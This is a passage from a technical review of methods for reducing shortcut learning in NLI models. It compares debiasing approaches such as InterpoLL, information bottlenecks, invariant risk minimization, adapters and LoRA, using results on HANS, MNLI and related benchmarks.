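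A second experiment used no pretraining. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and something harder to recognize in the bottom half, and the correct label depended on the bottom. When the top half always matched the label in training, the models ignored the bottom and scored 0% in the worst group. A new classifier trained on their internal vectors could still identify digits and clothing in the bottom half well, but not cars and trucks. When the correlation between the top half and the label was 99% or 95%, the new classifier succeeded with all three kinds of image.

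A model can therefore fail to learn the right features through ordinary training if the shortcut is perfect and the alternative is much harder to learn. The overlap shortcut in MNLI is not perfect, but we can't infer from a result on cars and trucks whether BERT learns enough syntax from MNLI.

Like group DRO, last-layer retraining requires someone to identify the shortcut first. It also works better with held-out balanced data than with reused training data. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

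### InterpoLL

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) cite Izmailov et al. (2022) to argue that most debiasing methods mainly improve the final layer. Their method, InterpoLL, is meant to change the representation as well.

It starts by training a small auxiliary model and treating the training examples that this model gets wrong as counterexamples. Then, whenever the main model processes one of the remaining examples x_i, the method picks a random counterexample x_j with the same label and mixes their representations:

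z_i = (1 − λ) × enc(x_i) + λ × enc(x_j), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 0.5

The final layer predicts the label from z_i, and training updates the whole model as usual. Counterexamples keep their own representations, and the model does no mixing at test time.

Suppose one number in the representation is 1 for high word overlap and 0 for low overlap. A typical entailed pair has a 1, and an entailed counterexample has a 0. Since λ averages 0.25, their mixture averages 0.75. For contradictions the values are reversed, and the mixture averages 0.25. The difference between the two labels shrinks from 1 to 0.5, so overlap is a weaker clue. Mixing does not change the features that typical examples and counterexamples of a label share.

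Korakakis and colleagues compared InterpoLL with nine other methods on BERT-base, using five seeds for each. The shared set-up makes the comparison useful. The stress test consists of MNLI items with misleading changes, such as a meaningless phrase added to the hypothesis.

| Method | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) | MNLI stress test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.9 ± 0.3 | 62.4 ± 1.3 | 62.9 ± 0.8 |
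| Product of experts | 83.8 ± 0.7 | 69.7 ± 1.5 | 61.9 ± 0.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 84.1 ± 0.4 | 71.8 ± 0.5 | 62.8 ± 0.9 |
| Confidence regularization | 84.7 ± 0.6 | 71.9 ± 1.8 | 62.5 ± 1.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | 84.4 ± 0.5 | 72.3 ± 0.9 | 63.1 ± 1.1 |
| Group DRO | 84.3 ± 0.4 | 72.5 ± 0.6 | 63.1 ± 1.5 |
| InterpoLL | 84.6 ± 0.5 | 75.6 ± 0.7 | 66.5 ± 0.8 |

Last-layer retraining did as well on HANS as the earlier methods that train all of BERT. BERT had apparently already learned most of what those methods use to improve on HANS during ordinary fine-tuning. But 72% accuracy is still far from solving HANS, and the remaining errors may well occur because BERT did not learn the features it needed.

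InterpoLL's lead of 3.1 points over group DRO is too large to be chance variation between seeds, but how much of its gain comes from targeting counterexamples is less clear. Mixup, an older method that mixes random pairs of examples and their labels, reached 69.3% on HANS without identifying any counterexamples. Its improvement over ordinary training was about half of InterpoLL's.

The paper's probes also do not show that InterpoLL removes the shortcut from the representation. Its compression for word overlap was 2.7 ± 0.3, compared with 2.9 ± 0.3 for ordinary training, a difference well within the noise. Product of experts (3.9) and confidence regularization (4.5) made overlap more accessible, as Mendelson and Belinkov also found. Last-layer retraining scored 3.0, as expected for a method that leaves the representation unchanged, yet it did slightly better on HANS than product of experts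 or confidence regularization. How easily a probe can find overlap is evidently a poor guide to whether a model relies on it.

### How far to trust the comparison

These results come from the team that proposed the winning method, and some of them are odd. When the researchers gave 5% of the training examples wrong labels, the ordinary model's MNLI accuracy fell from 84.9% to 41.8%. That drop is surprisingly large for so little noise, which suggests a problem with the experiment's set-up. The probing results for product of experts and Just Train Twice are also identical, which may be a copying error.

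Some of the baselines may be weak too. InterpoLL raised RoBERTa-large from 74.7% to 80.1% on HANS, but Bhargava and colleagues got 80.0% and 82.1% from ordinary fine-tuning of the same model with their two trainers. For BERT-base, InterpoLL's 75.6% is higher than the 69% they got with their better trainer.

*UNMASK*, from another team, partially checks these results but did not test InterpoLL. It also finds that product of experts and Just Train Twice improve BERT-base on HANS. However, it puts product of experts more than 5 points ahead of Just Train Twice, whereas Korakakis and colleagues put it 2 points behind, so the ranking of these older methods depends on the set-up.

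### Gains on HANS and gains elsewhere

The nine earlier methods gained 7 to 10 points on HANS and 17 to 20 on PAWS, the challenge set for Quora question pairs, but at most 0.2 on the MNLI stress test. Korakakis and colleagues also used GLUE-X, which tests models on other datasets for the same task. For example, a model trained on movie reviews is tested on product reviews, and one trained on MNLI is tested on SNLI. GLUE-X does not identify counterexamples, so the team compared only methods that do not need this information. Minimax learns which training examples to emphasize, the weak-learner method uses a small network as its bias-only model, and RNF tries to neutralize the shortcut in the representation.

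| Change from ordinary training (points) | HANS | MNLI stress test | GLUE-X, models trained on MNLI | GLUE-X, average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | +10.0 | −0.3 | +1.5 | +0.6 |
| Weak learner | +9.4 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| RNF | +7.5 | −0.7 | +1.1 | +0.1 |
| InterpoLL | +13.2 | +3.6 | +2.8 | +3.1 |

The paper does not report how much GLUE-X results vary across seeds, so the three earlier methods' average gains of 0.1 to 0.6 points could easily be due to chance. This test does not include product of experts, last-layer retraining or group DRO.

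The methods may have reduced reliance on shortcuts despite the small gains. SNLI shares many of MNLI's artifacts, so it is a poor test of reliance on them. On other datasets, most errors may come from unfamiliar vocabulary or topics, which debiasing does not address.

InterpoLL is the exception, gaining between 2.5 and 4.1 points on each of the six GLUE-X tasks. Mixup gained only 0.1 points on average, so mixing representations does not by itself explain InterpoLL's gains. If other teams can reproduce the result against well-trained baselines, it would be the best evidence in this comparison that debiasing can help on new data in general. The evidence for the older methods supports a narrower claim, that they make BERT more accurate on test items built to defeat a shortcut, usually while losing about a point or less on MNLI.

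## Bottlenecks that limit what the model can encode

Most debiasing methods need some indication of which features or examples are misleading. A bottleneck restricts the model without that information, in the hope that shortcuts will not get through. The term covers two quite different designs. An architectural bottleneck closes off a route through the model, for example by encoding the premise and the hypothesis separately. An information bottleneck leaves the architecture open but penalizes the model for how much its representation retains about the input. (Adapters also have a narrow layer, but the model's full representation can pass around it.)

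### Encoding each sentence separately

When BERT processes the premise and hypothesis together, its attention layers update each word's vector with information from all the other words. The vector for "lawyer" in the hypothesis can include information from "lawyer" in the premise and from the words that show whether the lawyer visited someone or was visited.

A Siamese model has no attention between the sentences. In the version that Bhargava and colleagues used, the encoder averages the final word vectors of each sentence. This gives one vector U for the premise and one vector V for the hypothesis, and the classifier receives

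[U, V, U − V, U * V]

where * multiplies the two vectors number by number.

The drawback of separate encoding is that the model has to summarize the premise without access to the hypothesis. For "The senator near the lawyer danced", U has to encode both who danced and who was near whom, because the hypothesis could be about either. A model that encodes the sentences together can extract just the relation it needs.

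Word overlap is much easier to detect when the sentences are encoded separately. Suppose the encoder only averaged fixed word vectors, with (1, 0) for "doctors", (0, 1) for "lawyer" and (1, 1) for "visited", and ignored "the". "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" would both become (0.67, 0.67), so U − V would be zero, as it would for two identical sentences. BERT's vectors depend on word order, so the real difference would not be zero. But a small difference is still an easy sign of high overlap, while the swapped roles leave a much weaker signal.

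The most informative Siamese result comes from a BERT-base version with trainable encoders, because this model learned much of the task, unlike those with frozen encoders. It reached 76.5% on MNLI with the study's better trainer, compared with 84% for ordinary BERT-base, but stayed near chance on HANS. Bhargava and colleagues suggest that ordinary BERT may owe much of its performance to attention between the sentences, which their classifier was too limited to replace, but they say this needs further experiments.

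### The information bottleneck

The second kind of bottleneck uses mutual information. I(A; B) is the average amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If X is the input, Y the label and Z the model's representation of the input, the aim is to minimize

β × I(X; Z) − I(Z; Y)

The first term penalizes all the information Z retains about the input, and the second rewards the information Z carries about the label. A higher β compresses the input more.

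Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2021), in *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, applied this objective to BERT and called the result VIBERT. Computing the two terms exactly is impractical, so the method uses a bound for each:

I(X; Z) ≤ average over x of KL[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)]

I(Z; Y) ≥ H(Y) + average of log q(y|z)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is never negative. The first bound replaces the true overall distribution of z with a simple one, r(z), which can only raise the estimate. In the second, q is the classifier, which cannot on average predict better than the true probabilities. H(Y) is the entropy of the labels, which training cannot change. Dropping it leaves a loss that ordinary training can minimize:

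loss = β × KL[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)] − log q(y|z)

The method compresses by adding noise. BERT reads the premise and hypothesis together as usual and produces its sentence vector. A small network turns this vector into K means μ(x) and K standard deviations σ(x), then draws a random sample:

z = μ(x) + σ(x) * ε, with each number in ε drawn from a standard normal distribution

Since all the randomness is in ε, training can still adjust μ and σ by gradient descent. The classifier receives only z. At test time, it uses the mean μ instead of a random sample.

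If r(z) is also a standard normal distribution, each number in z costs

½ × (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The penalty is zero if μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input, but then the encoded number is pure noise. If μ is instead +1 for one label and −1 for the other, with σ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.82 in natural-log units, or 1.18 bits. Telling two equally common labels apart takes at most 1 bit, so the bound is slightly higher than the information encoded. Raising σ to 1 lowers the penalty to 0.72 bits but makes it harder for the classifier to distinguish the labels.

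### Gains with little training data

VIBERT is mainly meant to reduce overfitting when there are few labelled examples. A pretrained model represents many features irrelevant to a given task, and in a small dataset some of them will match the labels by chance. The table gives average accuracy over three runs of BERT-base, with standard deviations.

| Training examples | BERT on MNLI (%) | VIBERT on MNLI (%) | Gain on MNLI (points) | Gain on SNLI (points) |
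|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49.9 ± 1.4 | 53.6 ± 0.9 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 500 | 59.8 ± 2.0 | 63.0 ± 1.1 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 65.2 ± 1.4 | 66.4 ± 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3,000 | 70.7 ± 0.7 | 71.9 ± 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| 6,000 | 73.1 ± 0.9 | 74.2 ± 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The gains shrink as the training set grows, as one would expect if the method mainly keeps the model from learning chance patterns. An artifact, however, remains a reliable pattern in the training distribution no matter how many examples a researcher collects. The full MNLI training set is also more than 60 times larger than the largest sample in the table.

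On the three datasets where Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested VIBERT without its information penalty, the added narrow layers alone provided more than half of the improvement. On RTE, a small NLI dataset, BERT-base scored 67.9% and VIBERT 70.5%. Setting β to zero, which removes the penalty but keeps the narrow layers, gave 69.6%.

### Gains on other datasets

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tested models trained on 6,000 SNLI or MNLI examples against 15 NLI datasets. VIBERT improved on ordinary BERT by an average of 5.5 points when trained on SNLI and 3.8 points when trained on MNLI. It did better on 13 of the 15 datasets in each case. Weight decay, an older method against overfitting, gained only about 1 point.

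The 15 datasets include test data from the same source as the training data, but this does not inflate the averages, since the gains would be about 6.1 and 4.8 points without these sets. A more serious problem is that the researchers chose the settings separately for each dataset, using its own development data. They tried up to 22 combinations of K and β for VIBERT, while ordinary BERT has neither setting. The researchers also report no spread across runs for these tests.

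Some of the largest gains are hard to interpret. On SPR, a dataset with two labels, VIBERT gained 15.5 points, from 50.2% to 65.7%. A model can improve on such a dataset by giving the more frequent label more often, and the paper does not report how well that strategy would do. On DPR, all three methods scored 49.95% after training on MNLI, which suggests that they gave the same label to every item.

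The most direct test of whether a model relies on shortcuts uses the hard items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. If VIBERT relies less on clues in the hypothesis, it should gain more on these items than on the full test set.

| Training data and test set | BERT (%) | VIBERT (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, all items | 80.54 | 81.81 | 1.27 |
| SNLI, hard items | 65.72 | 68.35 | 2.63 |
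| MNLI matched, all items | 72.73 | 74.67 | 1.94 |
| MNLI matched, hard items | 59.74 | 61.19 | 1.45 |
| MNLI mismatched, all items | 72.42 | 73.06 | 0.64 |
| MNLI mismatched, hard items | 60.55 | 61.03 | 0.48 |

The expected pattern appears on SNLI but not on MNLI, where the hard items gained slightly less than the full set. VIBERT seems to have improved slightly on MNLI overall without relying less on the hypothesis. The paper does not test on HANS, so it does not show how the method affects reliance on the overlap shortcut.

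Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues got a more favourable result from a probe. They froze each encoder, fed it only the hypotheses and trained a new classifier to predict the label from its representation. On the SNLI development set, this classifier reached 53.7% with ordinary BERT and 36.7% with VIBERT, which is close to chance. They conclude that VIBERT's representation is less biased.

The comparison is not quite even, because the VIBERT classifier learned from noisy samples and the BERT classifier did not. Both encoders had also been trained on sentence pairs, so a hypothesis alone was an unfamiliar input, and a strongly compressed representation may lose more of it. The small gains on hard items are better evidence of how the models handle complete pairs.

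### InfoBERT

*InfoBERT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) puts the bottleneck much earlier in the model, before BERT's attention layers combine the words. It penalizes the information that each word's vector retains about the word. A second term, the anchored feature regularizer, selects words that matter to the prediction but are not too sensitive to small changes, then strengthens the connection between them and the sentence vector.

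The main test was Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a set of examples that people wrote over several rounds to fool BERT and RoBERTa. The table gives test accuracy for RoBERTa-large.

| Training data | Ordinary training (%) | Bottleneck only (%) | Both terms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | 33.2 | 33.9 | 36.2 |
| SNLI, MNLI, FeverNLI and ANLI | 53.7 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

Without ANLI in the training data, the bottleneck alone gained only 0.7 points. Even the 3-point gain from both terms is weak evidence of better inference. It came from the second and third rounds of ANLI, where ordinary RoBERTa scored 27.6% and 24.8% and InfoBERT scored about 31% on each. These scores are all below the 33% or so expected from guessing among three labels, so a model can gain on these items just by making less consistent errors. On the first round, InfoBERT scored slightly lower than ordinary RoBERTa (47.3% against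 49.2%).

That objection does not apply to the second row, where all the scores are well above chance and the bottleneck alone raised the score by 2.5 points. But these models had been trained on ANLI examples, so the test was no longer fully out-of-distribution. The results also don't show how much scores varied across runs.

InfoBERT produced much larger gains against TextFooler, a program that replaces words to change a model's answer. On SNLI items altered to fool BERT-large, ordinary BERT-large scored 0% and BERT-large trained with InfoBERT scored 36.7%. On items altered to fool RoBERTa-large, the same two models scored 44.9% and 45.4%. Much of the first gain probably arose because the items targeted the ordinary model's weaknesses, which a differently trained model would not fully share.

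Resisting altered words is also different from avoiding shortcuts. Wang and colleagues prove a bound for changes that move each word's vector only slightly and keep the correct label the same. The bound doesn't cover swapping "doctors" and "lawyer" in a HANS pair.

The closest test of shortcut use is Adversarial SQuAD, where a distracting sentence can mislead a model that matches words from the question. On one part of this dataset, InfoBERT raised RoBERTa-large's F1 score from 72.9 to 78.5 without lowering its score on ordinary SQuAD. The bottleneck's own contribution is unclear because InfoBERT used both terms here, with β a thousand times smaller than for RoBERTa on NLI.

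### Nonparametric bottlenecks and recent work

The nonparametric variational information bottleneck (NVIB) restricts the set of word vectors that an attention layer can use. It turns each vector into a distribution with a mean, a variance and a weight. Training can add noise to a vector or remove it by reducing its weight to zero. The number of vectors can therefore vary with the length and content of the text, whereas VIBERT always uses a fixed K numbers.

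This could in principle limit comparisons between two sentences rather than remove them altogether, as a Siamese model does. But the published work has other aims. Fehr and Henderson (2023), in *Nonparametric Variational Regularisation of Pretrained Transformers*, converted pretrained models to this form and added noise without retraining them. They report better summaries of texts from unfamiliar domains.

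Newer papers apply NVIB to privacy (*Differential Privacy for Transformer Embeddings of Text with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck* (2026)) and to memorized training data (*An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026)). No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether NVIB, or any other information bottleneck, reduces reliance on shortcuts in NLI.

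### Does compression remove shortcuts?

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues give a general argument for why a bottleneck should remove shortcuts. The task can be solved without shortcuts, so shortcuts must be redundant once a model has the features it needs. They also suppose that a model would need many superficial features to match the performance of a few deep ones. The most compact representation would then keep the deep features and drop the rest.

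This may be plausible for clues in the hypothesis, which are spread over many words such as "nobody" and "sleeping", but it is much less plausible for word overlap. Whether the premise contains every word of the hypothesis is a single yes-or-no fact, while recording who did what to whom takes far more information. Also, if two features are redundant, a model can drop either one.

A small example shows what the objective itself prefers. Suppose there are two equally common labels and the representation has room for one bit. It can store the answer suggested by a shortcut or by a genuine cue. If a cue is right with probability a, for both labels alike, the information it carries about the label is

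1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

| Cue | Right in training (%) | Information about the label (bits) | Right where the shortcut is useless (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 90 | 0.53 | 50 |
| Genuine cue | 85 | 0.39 | 85 |

Both cues take up one bit, and the shortcut predicts the label better, so the bottleneck keeps the shortcut. Accuracy outside the training distribution is then 50% instead of the 85% the genuine cue would give. If the accuracies are swapped, so that the genuine cue is right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, the same objective keeps the genuine cue. Compression selects whatever predicts the training labels most efficiently, and the objective has no information about which pattern is spurious.

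Changing β does not help. At any β, keeping only the genuine cue is worse than keeping only the shortcut, because it uses as many bits and provides less information about the label. If the two cues make their errors independently, keeping both uses 1.76 bits and provides 0.68 bits about the label. For a model that must keep or drop each cue whole, keeping both is best when β is below about 0.2, keeping only the shortcut is best from there to 0.53, and keeping neither is best above 0.53. Even a model that kept both cues would follow the shortcut whenever they disagreed, because the shortcut is right more often in training.

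VIBERT's penalty was far below any of these thresholds. In the experiments with 200 to 6,000 examples, the published schedule never raised β above 0.0025. A penalty this small mostly discourages features that carry almost no information about the label. That fits the gains on small datasets, but it also means the penalty does little to discourage a shortcut that predicts the label well.

### Telling the bottleneck what to keep

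The bottleneck needs some other source of information about which patterns are stable. Training on data from several environments, such as different places or times, could provide it if the shortcut is more reliable in some than in others.

Suppose the shortcut in the example is right 95% of the time in one environment and 85% in another of the same size, while the genuine cue is right 85% of the time in both. The shortcut is right 90% of the time overall, but a classifier that assigns probability 0.90 to the label the shortcut indicates is underconfident in the first environment and overconfident in the second. A probability of 0.85 for the genuine cue is correct in both. Requiring the same classifier to be optimal in every environment therefore rules out the shortcut, even though it is the better predictor on average.

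Invariant risk minimization is a training method based on this requirement. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, combined it with a bottleneck. Their loss adds up three terms over the environments e:

loss = Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ × (dR_e(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)² + γ × Var(Φ)]

Φ is the model's output and R_e is its ordinary loss in environment e. The second term measures whether scaling the output up or down would lower the loss in that environment. It is zero only if rescaling would not lower the loss in any environment. The third term uses the variance of the output as a convenient substitute for its information content.

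The bottleneck complements invariance, which does not always exclude a shortcut. If the genuine feature determines the label perfectly, a classifier can give the shortcut some weight and still make no errors in any training environment. It can then fail when the shortcut takes unfamiliar values. The bottleneck removes the shortcut in this case because dropping it reduces the information the model encodes without reducing accuracy.

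Compression alone fails if the shortcut contains information about the label that the genuine features lack. Ahuja and colleagues give an example in which the genuine pattern depends on two features and the shortcut is a single, more accurate one. The bottleneck then favours the shortcut because it uses fewer features and predicts the label better. They prove that the combined method succeeds in both situations for linear models, under several further assumptions.

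Their experiments with real data used images. The table below gives test accuracy on coloured digits, where colour predicted the label in training but not in testing.

| Test | Ordinary training (%) | Bottleneck (%) | Invariance (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, digit determines the label | 60.3 ± 1.2 | 71.8 ± 0.7 | 61.5 ± 1.5 | 71.8 ± 0.7 |
| Coloured digits, noisy labels | 16.8 ± 0.8 | 50.2 ± 0.5 | 67.0 ± 1.7 | 67.7 ± 1.8 |
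| Terra Incognita (wild animals) | 49.8 ± 4.4 | 56.4 ± 2.1 | 54.6 ± 1.3 | 54.1 ± 2.0 |
| COCO (objects) | 22.7 ± 1.0 | 31.7 ± 2.4 | 18.5 ± 10.2 | 25.1 ± 1.0 |

The results on coloured digits largely match the theory. With noisy labels, the bottleneck alone stopped the model from following colour, but its accuracy was at chance for two labels, so it had not learned to use the digit instead. On the two sets of photographs, the bottleneck alone did better than the combination, which the researchers attribute partly to tuning.

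MNLI probably resembles the case with noisy labels. The meaning of a sentence pair does not always determine its label, so a word such as "nobody" can reveal which label the writer intended even when the meaning is ambiguous. In that case, the theory gives no reason to expect a bottleneck to work without invariance.

Suitable environments for NLI are also hard to find. The obvious candidates, the genres of MNLI or a combination of MNLI and SNLI, share too many artifacts.

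Other methods supply the missing information directly. *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026) gives the bottleneck only the inputs that a causal graph marks as stable. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) ties image representations to fixed text descriptions of each class, such as "a photo of a dog". For NLI, specifying which properties of a sentence pair are stable would require much the same knowledge of the shortcut as building a bias-only model.

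## Adapters and other ways of training few parameters

An adapter limits how much training can change a model, because the pretrained parameters stay fixed, whereas a bottleneck limits what the model can encode. Much of the appeal of adapters is that each new task needs only a small module instead of a full copy of the model. This practical benefit does not show whether adapters also reduce reliance on artifacts.

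### Adapters, LoRA and prefix tuning

An adapter takes the vector h that a frozen layer produces for each word and processes it in four steps:

1. A down-projection shortens the vector, for example from 768 numbers to 48 (a reduction factor of 16).
2. A non-linear function such as tanh transforms each of the 48 numbers. Without this step, the two projections would amount to a single linear one.
3. An up-projection lengthens the result to 768 numbers again.
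4. The adapter adds this result to the original vector h.

In symbols, this is

h′ = W_up × tanh(W_down × h + b_down) + b_up + h

If the projections' parameters are close to zero, h′ is almost the same as h, so training can start from a model that behaves like the pretrained one.

For BERT-base, the down-projection has 768 × 48 + 48 = 36,912 parameters and the up-projection has 48 × 768 + 768 = 37,632, which makes 74,544 per adapter. One adapter in each of the 12 layers adds about 0.9 million parameters, or 0.8% of the model.

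LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adjusts the model's existing weight matrices instead of adding layers. It keeps each matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices beside it:

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

A has r rows and B has r columns, where r is the rank, and α is a fixed scaling factor. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. B starts at zero, so here too, training begins from the pretrained model.

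Prefix tuning trains a few extra vectors and leaves the model's matrices unchanged. The attention layers treat these vectors as if they came from additional words in front of the text.

### What freezing could protect

The argument for these methods is that full fine-tuning on a biased dataset can overwrite the general knowledge of language a model gained in pretraining. Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued that full fine-tuning can distort pretrained features. This distortion can happen even when the dataset has no artifact.

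Suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₂. The pretrained model computes the feature w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with both weights equal to 1, so the feature equals the correct answer. A new output layer multiplies this feature by v, which starts at 0. In the training data, x₂ is always 0.

| What training changes | w₁ | w₂ | v | Prediction for x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | Prediction for x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
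| Only the output layer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Everything | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.79 |

Both versions fit the training data perfectly. Full training does this by raising v and w₁ together until their product is 1 (with small gradient steps, v² and w₁² rise by the same amount). The training data leaves w₂ unchanged, so the output layer no longer matches w₂, and the model is wrong when x₂ matters.

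The example assumes that the pretrained features are good. Adapters and LoRA also change the representation, so they could cause the same distortion, though probably less of it.

Reliance on an artifact is a different problem, because the training data itself rewards the wrong feature. Freezing BERT preserves its information about word overlap along with everything else. A very small module may even favour the shortcut. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A a single row a, so LoRA changes a layer's output for an input x by

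(α/r) × b × (a · x)

This computes one number from the input and adds a multiple of one fixed vector. If a · x measures overlap and b points towards "entailment", that is enough to implement the overlap shortcut. Working out who did what to whom probably takes more, so a small module might learn the easiest pattern first and have little capacity left for anything else.

### Small datasets and stable training

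Early evidence for adapters mostly concerns overfitting. *On the Effectiveness of Adapter-based Tuning for Pretrained Language Model Adaptation* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared adapters with full fine-tuning on many tasks, using two adapters in each layer. The table gives accuracy on the matched section of MNLI after training on small samples, averaged over five seeds. The adapters in these runs narrow to 64 numbers.

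| Model | Training examples | Full fine-tuning (%) | Adapters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1,000 | 57.4 ± 3.2 | 61.6 ± 0.9 |
| BERT-base | 5,000 | 69.6 ± 0.8 | 71.3 ± 0.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1,000 | 71.2 ± 0.9 | 71.0 ± 0.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 5,000 | 79.5 ± 0.4 | 80.2 ± 0.3 |

Only BERT gained much. Adapters improved RoBERTa-base by an average of 1.9 points on four small datasets from specialized fields such as biomedicine, but made little difference on four large datasets. As with VIBERT, the gains shrink with more data, which suggests that adapters protect against chance patterns rather than artifacts.

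Adapters were also less sensitive than full fine-tuning to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. He, Liu and colleagues trained models with 20 seeds at each of five rates. Full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base often collapsed at rates above 0.00004, while adapters remained fairly stable. *Robust Transfer Learning with Pretrained Language Models through Adapters* (2021) makes a related case for adapters. However, *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA, which also trains few parameters, is more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning.

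To test whether adapters preserve pretrained knowledge, He, Liu and colleagues measured how similar the model's representations of 5,000 words were to each other before and after training. Adapters changed these similarities less than full fine-tuning did at every layer. This supports the idea that freezing the pretrained weights limits distortion, but a representation can stay close to the original and still contain all the information a model needs to use a shortcut.

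They also argue that adapters should generalize better because they reach flatter minima, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. Flatness is weak evidence of better generalization. *Beyond LoRA* (Cadenhead, McGee and colleagues, 2026) describes an image-recognition experiment in which full fine-tuning had the sharpest minimum but the smallest generalization error, the paper's measure of overfitting. Full fine-tuning also had the lowest test accuracy, so a small generalization error does not show that a model is the best choice.

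The 2021 study came closest to an out-of-distribution test with XNLI, which covers NLI in 15 languages. The researchers trained a multilingual model on English and tested it on the other 14 languages, which it had seen only in pretraining. Adapters raised average accuracy from 78.6% to 79.4%. Freezing the pretrained weights may well have protected the model's knowledge of those languages. The result does not show that adapters reduce reliance on artifacts, because many artifacts, such as a link between negation and contradiction, could survive a change of language.

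### More than 350 question-answering models

Awadalla and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether training fewer parameters improves robustness. Their models ranged from 11 million to 175 billion parameters. All except the zero-shot models, which saw no examples of the task, used training data from SQuAD. They evaluated the models on SQuAD and 15 other question-answering datasets, drawn from sources such as Reddit, Amazon reviews, news articles, medical papers and school textbooks.

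They measured effective robustness, the OOD score beyond what a model's SQuAD score predicts. To make the trend approximately straight, they plotted scores p on a logit scale:

logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, a gain from 90% to 95% counts as much as one from 50% to 68%. This matters when comparing strong models with weak ones, because a strong model has less room to improve.

The comparison covered two kinds of adapter, prefix tuning and LoRA. None was noticeably more or less robust than full fine-tuning, whether the model marked the answer in the passage or generated it. RXF and FreeLB, two methods designed to improve robustness, made no noticeable difference to it either. Among fully fine-tuned models, architecture had no visible effect on robustness and size had very little.

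Zero-shot use and in-context learning, which leave the model's parameters unchanged, were more robust, with both well above the trend. In zero-shot use, the model receives only the passage and the question, while in-context learning adds a few solved examples to the prompt. This robustness did not make them the best choice on new data. The best in-context model and the best fine-tuned model had similar OOD scores, and the fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD.

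How closely a model fits the training data seems to affect robustness more than how many parameters are updated. The robustness of adapters did not fall between that of full fine-tuning and in-context learning, although it should have if updating fewer parameters were what preserved robustness. When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on 16 to 1,024 examples, more examples improved the SQuAD score but reduced effective robustness.

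How the model produces its answer may matter too. Models fine-tuned to generate the answer were more robust than models given a new output layer to mark it. This fits the distortion example, where an output layer that started at the right value would have left w₁ unchanged. But the two groups also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the output layer's effect.

Several features of the study limit what it shows about artifacts:

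- Its 15 OOD datasets are natural collections, not challenge sets, and Štefánik and colleagues found that some of them detect reliance on shortcuts much better than others. An average could hide a change in reliance on one shortcut.
- The small modules trained for 15 passes through SQuAD and the ordinary fully fine-tuned models for only two. The comparison therefore varies the length of training as well as the number of trained parameters.
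- Most fine-tuned models had only one run. Six runs of RoBERTa-large differed very little in average effective robustness, which makes this less worrying than it would be on HANS.
- The advantage of zero-shot and in-context use was not universal. On SearchQA, which consists of quiz questions with search results, only two of the larger models kept it.

The result is still strong evidence that adapters do not improve robustness in general. Evidence on particular shortcuts is much weaker, because the adapter scores Bhargava and colleagues reported for HANS came from single runs.

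### LoRA and planted artifacts

Researchers who plant an artifact can control exactly how well it predicts the label. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted tokens such as dates into training texts from one class, then trained models with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 64.

In one experiment, a single date marked one of two classes throughout the training data. When every test text contained a date, the model assigned more than 97% of the 25,000 texts to the marked class, regardless of their content. Frozen parameters evidently do not protect a model from a perfect shortcut. But the main experiments did not include full fine-tuning for comparison, so they do not show that LoRA is worse. *FiLoRA* (2026) made this comparison and found that full fine-tuning, ordinary LoRA and prompting all gave unstable answers when spurious features were removed. A version of LoRA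 designed to control which features the model relies on was more stable.

The effect of rank depended on the strength of the artifact. Models trained with higher ranks relied more on a single token placed in half of the affected class's texts, but appeared to rely less on the artifact when many tokens made up 10% of each affected text's length. The table shows how many points of accuracy the tokens added on IMDB film reviews in this stronger setting.

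| Model | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake Arctic, 22 million parameters | 20.14 | 8.26 | 6.97 |
| OpenELM, 270 million parameters | 18.51 | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

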